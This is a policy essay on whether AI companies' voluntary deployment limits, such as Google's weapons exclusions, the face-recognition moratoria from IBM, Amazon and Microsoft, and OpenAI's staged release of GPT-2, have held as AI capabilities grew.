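# Whether AI developers' voluntary limits on deployment survive growing capabilities

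## What a voluntary deployment limit is, and how growing capability strains it

A voluntary deployment limit is a promise by an AI developer to keep its systems out of certain uses, away from certain customers or behind restricted access, when no law requires it to. Deployment here means selling a system, publishing it or running it for a client. Google set an early limit in 2018 by ruling out weapons, and developers have since made promises about surveillance, policing, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

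A company gives up little by making such a promise while its systems cannot do the excluded job anyway. But AI systems have improved quickly, and a use that a company ruled out when its models were bad at it may become one of the most lucrative things they can do. Some promises have survived this change and others have not. It is hard to tell whether growing capability explains the difference, because markets, governments and the companies themselves changed over the same years.

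### Kinds of scope commitment

A "scope commitment" is any public promise by a developer to limit who uses its system, where or for what it is used, or how autonomously it operates.

- A purpose limit excludes a kind of use. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers of the company behind the Claude models may not use them to design weapons.
- An access limit restricts who can use a system, or through what channel. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved applicants do security work that its safeguards would otherwise block.
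- A place or customer limit shuts out whole countries or classes of buyer. Anthropic's customers may not give anyone access in breach of its Supported Regions Policy.
- An autonomy limit keeps a person in the process. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, credit and law enforcement without human review.
- A capability-conditional limit takes effect only when a system passes a stated threshold. A developer might promise to hold back any model that could guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction until it has safeguards to stop that.

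In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky gives an example of a capability-conditional limit, which the primer calls an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment until it has safeguards Y. The threshold in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to create a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) that they make and release a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so developers rely on easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and can leave a margin by acting when a model comes close to the threshold.

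Many safety promises don't meet this definition. A promise to test a model, for example, doesn't limit deployment until someone specifies what happens if the results are bad. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the White House to have people probe their models for dangerous abilities. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not specify how the results would affect the decision to deploy.

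### The documents that carry them

Developers put scope commitments in four sorts of document. The sort matters because it settles who can change the words.

A principles page is a short public statement of what a company stands for and what it will not do. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, which the company can change, list three things it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

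A usage policy is the set of rules a developer imposes on its customers. It is longer and more exact than a principles page, and the developer can enforce it by cutting off an account. It also changes often. The change log in OpenAI's policy has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026.

Most limits that depend on a model's capabilities appear in frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because most of the companies use wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

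A contract is the only one of the four that a developer cannot change alone, so it is the most secure place to put a limit. But outsiders can rarely read it, and it can loosen a public rule as easily as tighten it. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers when it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anyone who reads only the public policy may therefore be wrong about what a given agency is allowed to do.

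### Six outcomes

The possible outcomes for a scope commitment over the years fall into six categories, and each needs a test that someone outside the company could apply.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Kept | The words still stand, and no known release, contract or use contradicts them. |
| Widened on its stated condition | The promise named in advance what would end or loosen it, and that has come about. |
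| Reinterpreted | The words are the same or nearly so, but the developer now permits something that a reader would earlier have thought excluded. |
| Excepted | The rule stands for everyone else, while a particular customer or programme may do what it excludes. |
| Withdrawn | The developer has deleted the promise or put a weaker one in its place, on no condition that it had named. |
| Not observable | Public evidence cannot settle the matter. |

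A developer that restricts a model to vetted partners until its safeguards pass a certain test, and then opens it to everyone, has kept its commitment, though people often report such cases, shown in the second row, as broken promises. Even the White House commitments had an end condition, since the companies intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

A stated condition must specify when a limit can change. OpenAI's policy includes the line "We update as we learn", and Anthropic's has something similar, but such lines reserve a power to change the rules without specifying when the company will use it. If they counted as stated conditions, no developer could ever break a promise. Escape clauses are a harder case. They let a developer lower its own safeguards in stated circumstances, usually when a competitor lacks those safeguards. They have the merit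 of depending on facts about the world, but the developer normally judges whether the circumstances have arrived.

Reinterpreting a limit is easy to confuse with merely clarifying its wording. When Anthropic rewrote its law-enforcement rules in 2025, it stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may well be right, and readers can check by comparing how the old and new rules treat a specific use, such as tracking a suspect's phone.

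*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation. Companies have decent reasons to keep security arrangements private, so some that scored zero may be fully compliant.

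*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) sorts changes in this way. It traced 710 commitments across successive versions of safety frameworks and coded each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or added. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Many of these commitments concern testing, disclosure or governance rather than limits on deployment. The 75% is also not a rate of broken promises, because the scheme has no separate code for a loosening that the original text had foreseen.

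### How capability acts on a limit

The most obvious effect of better models is that refusing to sell them costs more. A model that misreads one document in five is of little use to an intelligence agency or an arms maker, so a company loses little by refusing to sell it to them. Once the model is reliable, refusing means giving up significant revenue. Capability also gets cheaper to reproduce. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, this brings in more developers over time, which makes it less likely that all of them follow any given practice.

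Growing capability also changes what a limit covers, even when its wording stays the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The US government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is nearly harmless by itself, and for a long time nobody had the staff to combine them all. A capable model can combine them automatically, for any person, at massive scale. A promise to refuse "unlawful surveillance" would therefore permit far more in 2026 than it did in 2018, even if neither the promise nor the law had changed. Growing capability has less effect on a ban that names the activity, such as Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent "through analysis of previously collected data".

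Definitions that refer to the state of the art also shift as models improve. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could keep improving its models without the commitments ever applying to them. Wang and colleagues record that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own best model.

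Growing capability can weaken or strengthen a limit, depending on the reason the developer gave for it. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, chiefly because today's systems are not reliable enough. He allows that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make the systems more reliable. A limit based on unreliability weakens as the models improve, at least once the oversight that Amodei also asks for exists. His objection to mass domestic surveillance rests on rights, so it becomes stronger as models get better at surveillance.

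If developers act on the reasons they give, limits based on unreliability should loosen as systems improve, while limits based on rights should hold or tighten. If developers drop both kinds together, the stated reasons probably had little influence on the limits. Companies do cite capability when they revise their limits. OpenAI, for example, attributes the evolution of its national security approach to changes in "AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". This is evidence of how the company explains its decisions, but it gives little indication of which of the three changes mattered.

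### Time inconsistency

Economists call it time inconsistency when a promise is worth making now but worth breaking later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and it was part of the work that won them the 2004 prize in economics.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) describes a government that pledges a tax cut to firms that invest. The firms believe the pledge and build factories. Once the factories are built, the government can raise more revenue by withdrawing the tax cut. This can happen even if the government was sincere and its goals have not changed, because the pledge can no longer influence the firms' decision to build.

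A developer's incentive to keep a scope commitment can weaken in the same way. Making the commitment may win over recruits who would not work on weapons, customers who want a careful supplier, and lawmakers who might otherwise have regulated. Some years later, the developer has already received much of that benefit, and the market it gave up has grown. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can resign and customers can cancel, while a factory stays where it is. A developer that breaks its commitment therefore does lose something, and whether the commitment survives depends mostly on how much.

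People who expect this will discount the promise from the start, which is why economists care about credibility. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how the United States might reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will hold. It describes two ways to make a commitment credible. One is a costly signal, which for a developer might mean turning down a large contract. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A developer could come close to this by giving an outside body a veto over certain sales.

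Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that are hard to change, but such rules leave policymakers stuck when something unexpected happens. Later reformers mostly preferred to give the decision to someone with less temptation, such as an independent central bank. AI developers face the same trade-off between commitment and flexibility, but more acutely, because they encounter something unexpected every few months.

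### A rule for when a limit fails

A little arithmetic shows what growth does to a promise of this sort. Suppose that a developer keeps a limit for as long as

B ≤ R + pF

where B is the yearly gain from dropping the limit, R is the loss of reputation, staff and customers that would follow, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of that penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that B starts at $20 million and doubles every year, while R is $100 million, p is 0.2 and F is $50 million. The right-hand side is then 100 + 0.2 × 50, or $110 million. The limit holds for the first two years, when B reaches $40 million and then $80 million, but fails in year 3, when B reaches $160 million. For the limit to survive year 3, the right-hand side would have to be $160 million. That requirement doubles with each further year, to $320 million in year 4 and $640 million in year 5.

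It is instructive to see what helps.

| Change to the illustrative figures | Right-hand side | Limit fails in |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110m | Year 3 |
| Penalty is certain (p = 1) | $150m | Year 3 |
| Penalty is ten times larger (F = $500m) | $200m | Year 4 |
| Penalty is certain and ten times larger | $600m | Year 5 |
| R grows by half each year | Rising | Year 6 |
| R doubles each year | Rising | Never |

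Making the fine ten times larger delays the limit's failure by one year. A loss of reputation that grows with the business delays it much longer, and if that loss keeps pace with B, the limit never fails. So whether the right-hand side grows matters more than how large it is.

Yearly doubling is not an extreme assumption in this industry. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, although total revenue is not B and one company's best year doesn't establish a trend. R has probably grown too, because a company that has grown twelvefold has many more customers to offend.

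However, R depends on people noticing. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public assessment, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That pressure works only on changes that the public can see. Zhu checked whether a reader could identify each change, and its direction, from the developer's own account of the revision. The reader could not do this for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no human coder checked it independently, but the gap appears in seven of the eight revisions for which Zhu could measure it.

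The value of p is small for most voluntary promises but seldom zero. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments often become industry best practice, which can be the basis for negligence suits. California also now fines large developers that violate their own published frameworks.

The rule is crude because it sets one year's gain against a loss that may come only once. A developer that looked three years ahead would count 20 + 40 + 80, or $140 million, and drop the limit on the first day. The rule also has no term for conviction. Amodei states that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Perhaps the company thought it right to do so, or perhaps it valued its standing in Washington at more than that. Nobody outside the company can measure R, so a defender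 of the rule can always suppose that R was large. The rule helps in working out whether a change in circumstances makes a developer more or less likely to keep a limit, but it cannot prove why a particular company acted as it did.

### Rival causes

Capability has risen every year since 2018, so almost any change to a limit will have coincided with a rise in capability. Comparing developers is therefore more informative than looking at when limits changed. If two developers had similar models in the same month, and one kept a limit that the other dropped, capability alone cannot explain the difference. There are four other possible explanations.

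Competition can lead a developer to drop a limit even when its own models have barely changed. Once a rival sells the excluded use, the developer's limit no longer prevents that use, and customers may switch to the rival. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in Fortune (2025), lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall collectively without any company appearing to lag behind the others.

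A change of government alters the penalties and favours a developer can expect, but it need not end the developer's promises. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the voluntary commitments Biden's administration had secured.

Ownership affects who weighs B against R, and outside investors may care more about B and less about R than founders do. When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Voting rights can limit investors' influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues.

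Finally, customer pressure can make a limit on one use put all of a developer's business with that customer at risk. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use", which would let it do whatever the law permits regardless of the developer's own policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was threatening to pull Anthropic's contract. Under the rule, such a threat immediately adds the value of the entire contract to B, even if the models have not improved.

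## 2018–2020: Google rules out weapons, and three companies stop selling face recognition to police

Google's 2018 limit resulted from a dispute with its staff. The company was working for the US Defense Department on Project Maven, which applied AI to drone footage. The department wanted to turn its huge volume of data into "actionable intelligence and insights" (quoted in Global News). Castelino (2018) pointed out in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the results could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Many employees feared this, although Diane Greene, a Google director, insisted otherwise.

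In April about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and publish a policy against ever building warfare technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They also wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the contract any less risky for Google, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018). A dozen employees resigned and a second petition followed. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and, a week later, on June 7, published its AI Principles, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles were much narrower than the policy the employees had asked for.

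### Google's four exclusions

The principles consist of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list of four kinds of AI that Google "will not design or deploy". Google described them all as "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. But each exclusion has a qualifier, and what the exclusion rules out depends largely on how one reads that qualifier.

The broadest exclusion covers technologies likely to cause "overall harm", but the next sentence allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if the company believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Almost any military project could pass this test if the person judging it thinks the project makes the country safer.

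The weapons exclusion also covers anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. This clearly includes a missile guidance system, but software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is harder to classify. Its designer could describe its principal purpose as sorting images, and its help is arguably not direct, because an analyst, a commander and a pilot may all make decisions between the software's output and a death. But "implementation" can be read to mean how the military uses the software in practice, so the exclusion plausibly applies if the military uses it to find targets.

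Google ruled out technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but it named no treaty, court or other body that could settle what those norms are. States have very different rules for watching each other and their own residents, so a norm they all accept would forbid rather little.

The last exclusion covers technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It depends on a technology's purpose rather than its effects. It also adds little to the limits on weapons, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants.

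Google could have made a decent case that these principles allowed it to renew Maven, but it had already decided to let the contract lapse. Anyone who read the principles as a ban on projects like Maven was relying more on when and why Google published them than on the text.

Google came closer to what the staff wanted in a sentence below the list: "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". This sentence doesn't mention principal purposes, but it describes what the company was doing in June 2018 and is not a commitment about later years.

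### The military work that Google kept

In the same passage, Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in "many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also planned to look actively for more. Google was therefore still willing to have the Pentagon as a customer, except for certain purposes.

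Google also said it would weigh several factors in judging a project, including whether the company was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". An army that rents ordinary Google software and uses it to plan strikes is therefore less of a problem under the principles than one that commissions a targeting system. In remarks made within days and reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), the internet ethicist Irina Raicu noted that a military may repurpose AI built for something else, and asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing its product. This problem grows with capability, since a more general model needs less custom work before an army can use it.

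An early article, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), described the company's commitment as vague. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a ban on everything an army finds useful would also cover ordinary tools such as email. A more serious problem is that the principles did not provide for outside review or commit Google to publishing its decisions, so outsiders have had little way to tell how strictly the company applied them.

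Google also left itself free to change the list. It said it was willing to adapt as it learned, and a later version, Google's *AI Principles*, includes the line "this list may evolve" after the exclusions. In neither statement did Google specify an event that would end a limit. When it removed the list in February 2025, after more than six and a half years, it was therefore withdrawing a promise rather than acting on a condition it had set.

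### IBM gives up a kind of product

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. Between June 8 and June 11, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a limit on face recognition. Only Amazon set a one-year moratorium, though people often treat the three limits as the same. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, for example, attributes a one-year moratorium to all three companies.

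IBM withdrew a product but did not promise to stop selling to police. Arvind Krishna, its chief executive, wrote to five members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The letter also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights (IBM, 2020). Krishna called for a national dialogue on whether and how police should use face recognition, and described AI as a powerful tool that can help them. IBM gave no date or condition for ending the limit. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that the company had told The Verge, a technology news site, that it would also stop developing and researching the technology.

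"General purpose" has no settled meaning here. It could mean software that IBM sells off the shelf to any buyer, in which case IBM could still build a system for a single client. IBM's later work for the British government is consistent with its limit only if the term is read in some such way.

The first deal became public two months after the letter. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had signed a £7 million contract with IBM for part of a police database, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. IBM was to supply the platform police would use to search for matches, while the matching algorithm belonged to an existing police system.

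The second contract was much larger. IBM's deal is worth about £55 million and runs from June 2023 to June 2028, according to the official award notice, the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). Wilding reported from the contract documents, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that the work starts with fingerprints, moves on to face recognition for immigration and ends with face matching for law enforcement. The platform compares one photograph with a whole database, which engineers call one-to-many matching. In September 2020 IBM had described this as the type of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

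IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the company still did not offer general purpose face recognition, and that the platform could not take in the video normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. His account is a fair reading of the 2020 letter alone, but it is hard to reconcile with what IBM wrote three months later about one-to-many matching. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling them.

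The matching software may come from another company, Idemia, rather than IBM. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives test results for the Idemia algorithm planned for a new national face matching service. If that service runs on IBM's platform, IBM could also say that it supplies no "IBM facial recognition".

IBM reinterpreted its limit. A large government customer explains this better than growing capability does, because Mufti's defence did not depend on face recognition having become more accurate or less biased since 2020. The political moment had also passed. TechSpot found that the blog post carrying Krishna's letter had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, more than a year before the larger contract.

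### Amazon's year becomes indefinite

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the face recognition technology in Rekognition, its image and video analysis service. It made an exception for organisations such as Thorn, which use Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules, but the moratorium was due to end whether or not Congress acted.

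Congress passed no law on face recognition in that time. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The company gave no explanation and set no new condition.

The ban that customers agree to is narrower than the one Amazon announced. Computer Weekly found that an archived copy of the company's terms of service from June 24, 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and that one from June 26 restricted it to "criminal investigations", a phrase that is not in the announcement. The terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in force in May 2026 keep that wording and bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to identify or locate missing persons.

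The same terms set separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that compares faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition. Except in emergencies, it also needs an independent review, such as a warrant, before it keeps a specific person under sustained surveillance. These rules would have little point if the moratorium covered every such agency. Amazon defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, but does not define "police department" alongside it. The FBI fits this definition but would not usually be called a police department.

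The gap became public in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project with Rekognition. The Justice Department's summary referred to finding nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to face recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation, and denied that it had relaxed the moratorium. Amazon may well be right, since sorting pictures of weapons doesn't involve comparing faces. But it could give the same answer if the FBI were comparing faces, because the terms arguably allow that.

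Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to police there, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has kept the moratorium.

Judging by the wording of its terms, Amazon has kept its limit five years longer than it originally promised. Outsiders cannot see whether federal agents use Rekognition to compare faces.

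### Microsoft waits for a law

On June 11, 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Smith acknowledged that Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). B, the yearly gain from dropping the limit in the previous section's rule, was therefore probably small at first.

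Microsoft then put the ban into its contracts. The product terms for Azure, its cloud service, forbid any use of face recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States, so a department can't get the service through a contractor. Microsoft may immediately suspend a customer for a breach. The terms leave out the condition about a national law, so if Congress passes one, the contractual ban will continue until Microsoft removes it. Microsoft will also decide whether the law is sufficiently "grounded in human rights".

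In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to face recognition. In 2024 it extended the police ban to its Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, and barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had already refused to build such a system for a police department in California, so there was some demand by then.

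Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct applies both rules to customers of its AI services generally. The rule on American police covers only "state or local" departments, which leaves out federal agencies, much as Amazon's wording does. Microsoft can update the code on its own, but it has kept the limit that Smith announced and now refuses more uses.

### Axon and the body-camera trial

Axon makes body cameras for police. In 2019 its ethics board advised against adding face matching to them, mainly because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed not to sell it for the time being. Better accuracy could in principle remove that objection, so Axon is a useful test of whether companies loosen their limits as the technology improves.

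In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of face matching on Axon cameras. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the algorithm came from another company, Corsight AI. When an officer started recording, the system compared the faces it captured with a watch list of "high-risk offenders", and officers trained in face recognition then reviewed the possible matches. A "critical fault" stopped all matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks to make up for it.

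Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for the trial. The police replied that the law required them to submit a privacy assessment, not to obtain permission. Ben Henderson, who chairs the city's police commission, said the commission had raised no objection because the trial was only a proof of concept, meant to collect data for further assessment.

Henderson treated accuracy as something still to be determined, rather than citing better accuracy as a reason. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. Corsight's system had passed an independent assessment by the British Standards Institution, but Essex Police in England had paused its use of a Corsight model after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. As of April 2026, the Edmonton police had not published their report on the trial.

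Axon has not put face matching on all its cameras. Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* reported that Ottawa's police board approved a plan in June 2026 to buy Axon cameras, and that the force's list of risks includes the line "No facial recognition or biometric identification used". So far, Axon appears to have made an exception for one customer. If it starts to sell the feature generally, whether its limit has held will depend on whether it can show that its ethics board's objection no longer applies.

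Microsoft's code of conduct was already in force when the trial began, and it bars police everywhere from a use very close to what Edmonton was testing. Differences in capability don't easily explain why Microsoft refused and Axon took part, because Axon used an algorithm from an outside supplier. A more likely reason is that Axon sells mainly to police forces, whereas Microsoft loses little business by refusing them this product.

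### Did the end conditions matter?

| Company | End condition announced | Where the company put the limit | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Principles page | Withdrawn |
| IBM | None | Letter to Congress | Reinterpreted |
| Amazon | One year | Terms of service | Kept, with federal use not observable |
| Microsoft | A national law | Product terms and code of conduct | Kept |
| Axon | None fixed, but the board's objection was unreliability | Company statement | Excepted for one trial |

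The two companies that announced a definite end condition have kept their limits. Five cases are too few to show that such conditions make a limit last, and Amazon's moratorium counts against the idea because it still stands despite having had no end condition since May 2021.

The condition affected when a company had to decide whether to keep its limit. Amazon's ban was set to last one year, so the company had to decide publicly in 2021, when the protests were recent and letting the ban lapse would have attracted attention. Microsoft has faced no such deadline. Google and IBM could each choose when to decide, and the public learned of IBM's new interpretation of its commitment largely from procurement documents and journalists.

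The wording probably mattered more. Amazon and Microsoft each named a product and a class of customer, and put the ban into terms that customers must accept, so an employee can check whether an account breaks it. Deciding whether a system is "general purpose", or what its "principal purpose" is, takes judgment, and the people making that judgment work for the company that wants the sale. Exact wording also leaves room for dispute, because a customer just outside it, as the FBI seems to be with Amazon, can argue that the ban never applied.

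The main rival explanation is how much revenue each company's limits put at risk. American police departments are a small market for Amazon and Microsoft, so both companies could keep their limits at little cost even as the software improved. Google's exclusions covered weapons and surveillance for every government, a market that grew enormously as AI became more useful to armies. The companies with the clearest wording also had the least revenue to lose, so these cases can't separate the effect of clear wording from the effect of low financial stakes.

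## 2019–2022: Language and image models are released in stages, then opened to all

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. This limited who could have the product, whereas Google, Amazon and Microsoft had earlier limited what customers could do with theirs.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually published their models along with their papers, but OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, and held back the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam.

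The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss it. It did not say what would end the restriction, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish successively larger versions of its language model and study the effects of each before publishing the next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found text from three of the versions. OpenAI published the scores with the final release, which the technology news site Synced (2019) reported on November 5.

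| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for signs of misuse between releases by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. The company found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November the company had seen no one write code for misuse. The researchers acknowledged that this method could not detect governments or sophisticated criminals, who are unlikely to plan in public.

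Outside partners tested how the model could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI released the full model anyway. One reason it gave was that the full model's output was only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version, so it would add little to what people could already download. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can end up releasing far more capable models without any single comparison showing a large increase.

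OpenAI did not make release conditional on good detection of machine-written text either. In August it wrote that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the one it published in November was about 95% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, it wrongly flags 990.

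In its August statement, OpenAI said for the first time what might stop the full release: a finding from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI judged that neither gave it reason to stop. The limit therefore counts as widened in line with its stated condition, although OpenAI added that condition six months late and worded it loosely.

### Other people build the same model

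The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Although he had used the same amount of hardware, his model turned out to be much weaker. On one standard test, where lower is better, it scored 109 against GPT-2's 8.6, according to his *Addendum*.

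In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and that the students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that withholding the model could not work if copying it was this easy, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. The dataset they built was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

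The last stage of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did very little to limit access to comparable models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

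During those nine months, other people became able to build GPT-2, though the model itself had not become more capable. Clark (2024) estimated in *Import AI 375* that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. The cost fell 200-fold, or nearly threefold a year, and at that rate a $50,000 training run would cost about $6,000 after two years. Withholding a model can delay others from having one like it, but only briefly unless the developer has a long lead.

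### The argument over withholding

Many academics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. As Howard summarised their complaint, GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, and the only possible reason to keep it secret was to generate hype. He thought they were missing the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology, and the laypeople he had spoken to were amazed.

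Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives, and it may have wanted both attention and caution. But the company itself recorded a drawback of the publicity. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning seems to have attracted some people interested in misusing the model.

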